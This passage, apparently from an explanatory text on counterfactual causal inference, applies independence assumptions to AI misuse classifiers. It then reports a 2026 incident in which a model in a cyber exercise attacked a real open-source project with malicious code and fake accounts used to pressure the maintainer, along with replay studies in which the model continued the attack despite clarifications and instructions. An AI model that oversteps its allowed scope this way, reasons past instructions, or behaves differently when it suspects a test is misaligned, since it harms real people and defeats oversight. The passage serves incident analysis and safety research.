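Galhotra and Halpern get a unique answer by adding independence assumptions. They assume that the tables of different variables work independently, which is equivalent to the independences that any Bayesian network already implies. They also assume that the rows of a single table are independent, so knowing how a deployment would fare without a classifier doesn't help predict how it would fare with one. The chance that misuse would occur without a classifier but not with one is then 0.20 × 0.92 = 18.4%. Dividing by the 20% chance of misuse without a classifier gives a 92% chance that a classifier would have prevented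 a given incident.

Under these assumptions, every counterfactual probability is a sum of products of table entries, so ordinary records are enough to estimate it if they include the relevant combinations of parents. The barrier example again gives 91.5%. The assumptions also pass the test that the twin network failed, because when the barrier fails in both copies, both use the same row and so have the same outcome.

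According to Galhotra and Halpern, independence between rows is reasonable when the analyst can observe all of a variable's parents and they screen it off from every other influence. It fails when a hidden factor affects several rows. Suppose that determined attackers target a fifth of high-hazard deployments, always succeed without a classifier and succeed 40% of the time with one, while the other deployments suffer no misuse. The table still gives misuse rates of 20% without a classifier and 8% with one. But any deployment that suffered misuse must have been a target, so a classifier would have prevented the misuse with probability 60%, not the 92% that independence implies. Adding a node for whether a deployment is a target corrects the answer. Records of misuse rarely include how determined the attacker was, so the 92% would usually be too high.

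### Replaying an AI incident

Investigators can restart an AI model from the moment before an incident, whereas they cannot repeat the dig in Sun Prairie. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. In one run the model attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

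The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise, so it might have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In each replay, the model continued from the summary, and another AI model, without internet access, simulated the responses to its commands.

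With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays that had 16 clarifications. The model's answers therefore behaved like an indicator rather than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with its task.

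With an explicit instruction not to attack added to the 16 clarifications, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This result is easier to interpret than the classifier example because, when harm is certain without a safeguard, the case could not have escaped harm by chance, so the lowest and highest possible answers are the same. Since all 25 replays without the instruction led to an attack, the instruction would have prevented an attack from that point with a probability of about 88%, or 69% to 97% allowing for sampling error in the 3 of 25.

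The replays begin when the model was about to submit the code, so they cannot show what an instruction in the original prompt would have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in only 9 of the 43 original runs. An instruction in the original prompt might have kept the model from considering the attack at all, or the model might have forgotten the instruction after many hours of work.

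The replays also differ from the original event. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with neutral ones in every replay, even those without clarifications. The model's choices also involve chance, so 25 replays show how often it would attack from that position, not what it would have done in the original run. This distinction matters little when all 25 replays have the same outcome. The model may also have noticed that the responses were simulated, a form of the test awareness that complicates other evaluations.

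Changing the model instead of the facts gives a more hopeful but less certain result. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, never continued the attack from the same position. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, which it might not have done in the original exercise.

They also ran 100 new simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. That figure helps predict how the model would behave in similar exercises, but it does not show what would have stopped the July attack.

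The replays also don't show whether Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped the incident, because AISI had switched them off for the original exercise and left them off in the replays. AISI could find out by running the same replays with the classifiers on. No replay is needed to assess the effect of removing internet access. Without any connection, the malicious code could not have reached the project, whatever the model believed about the maintainer. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.
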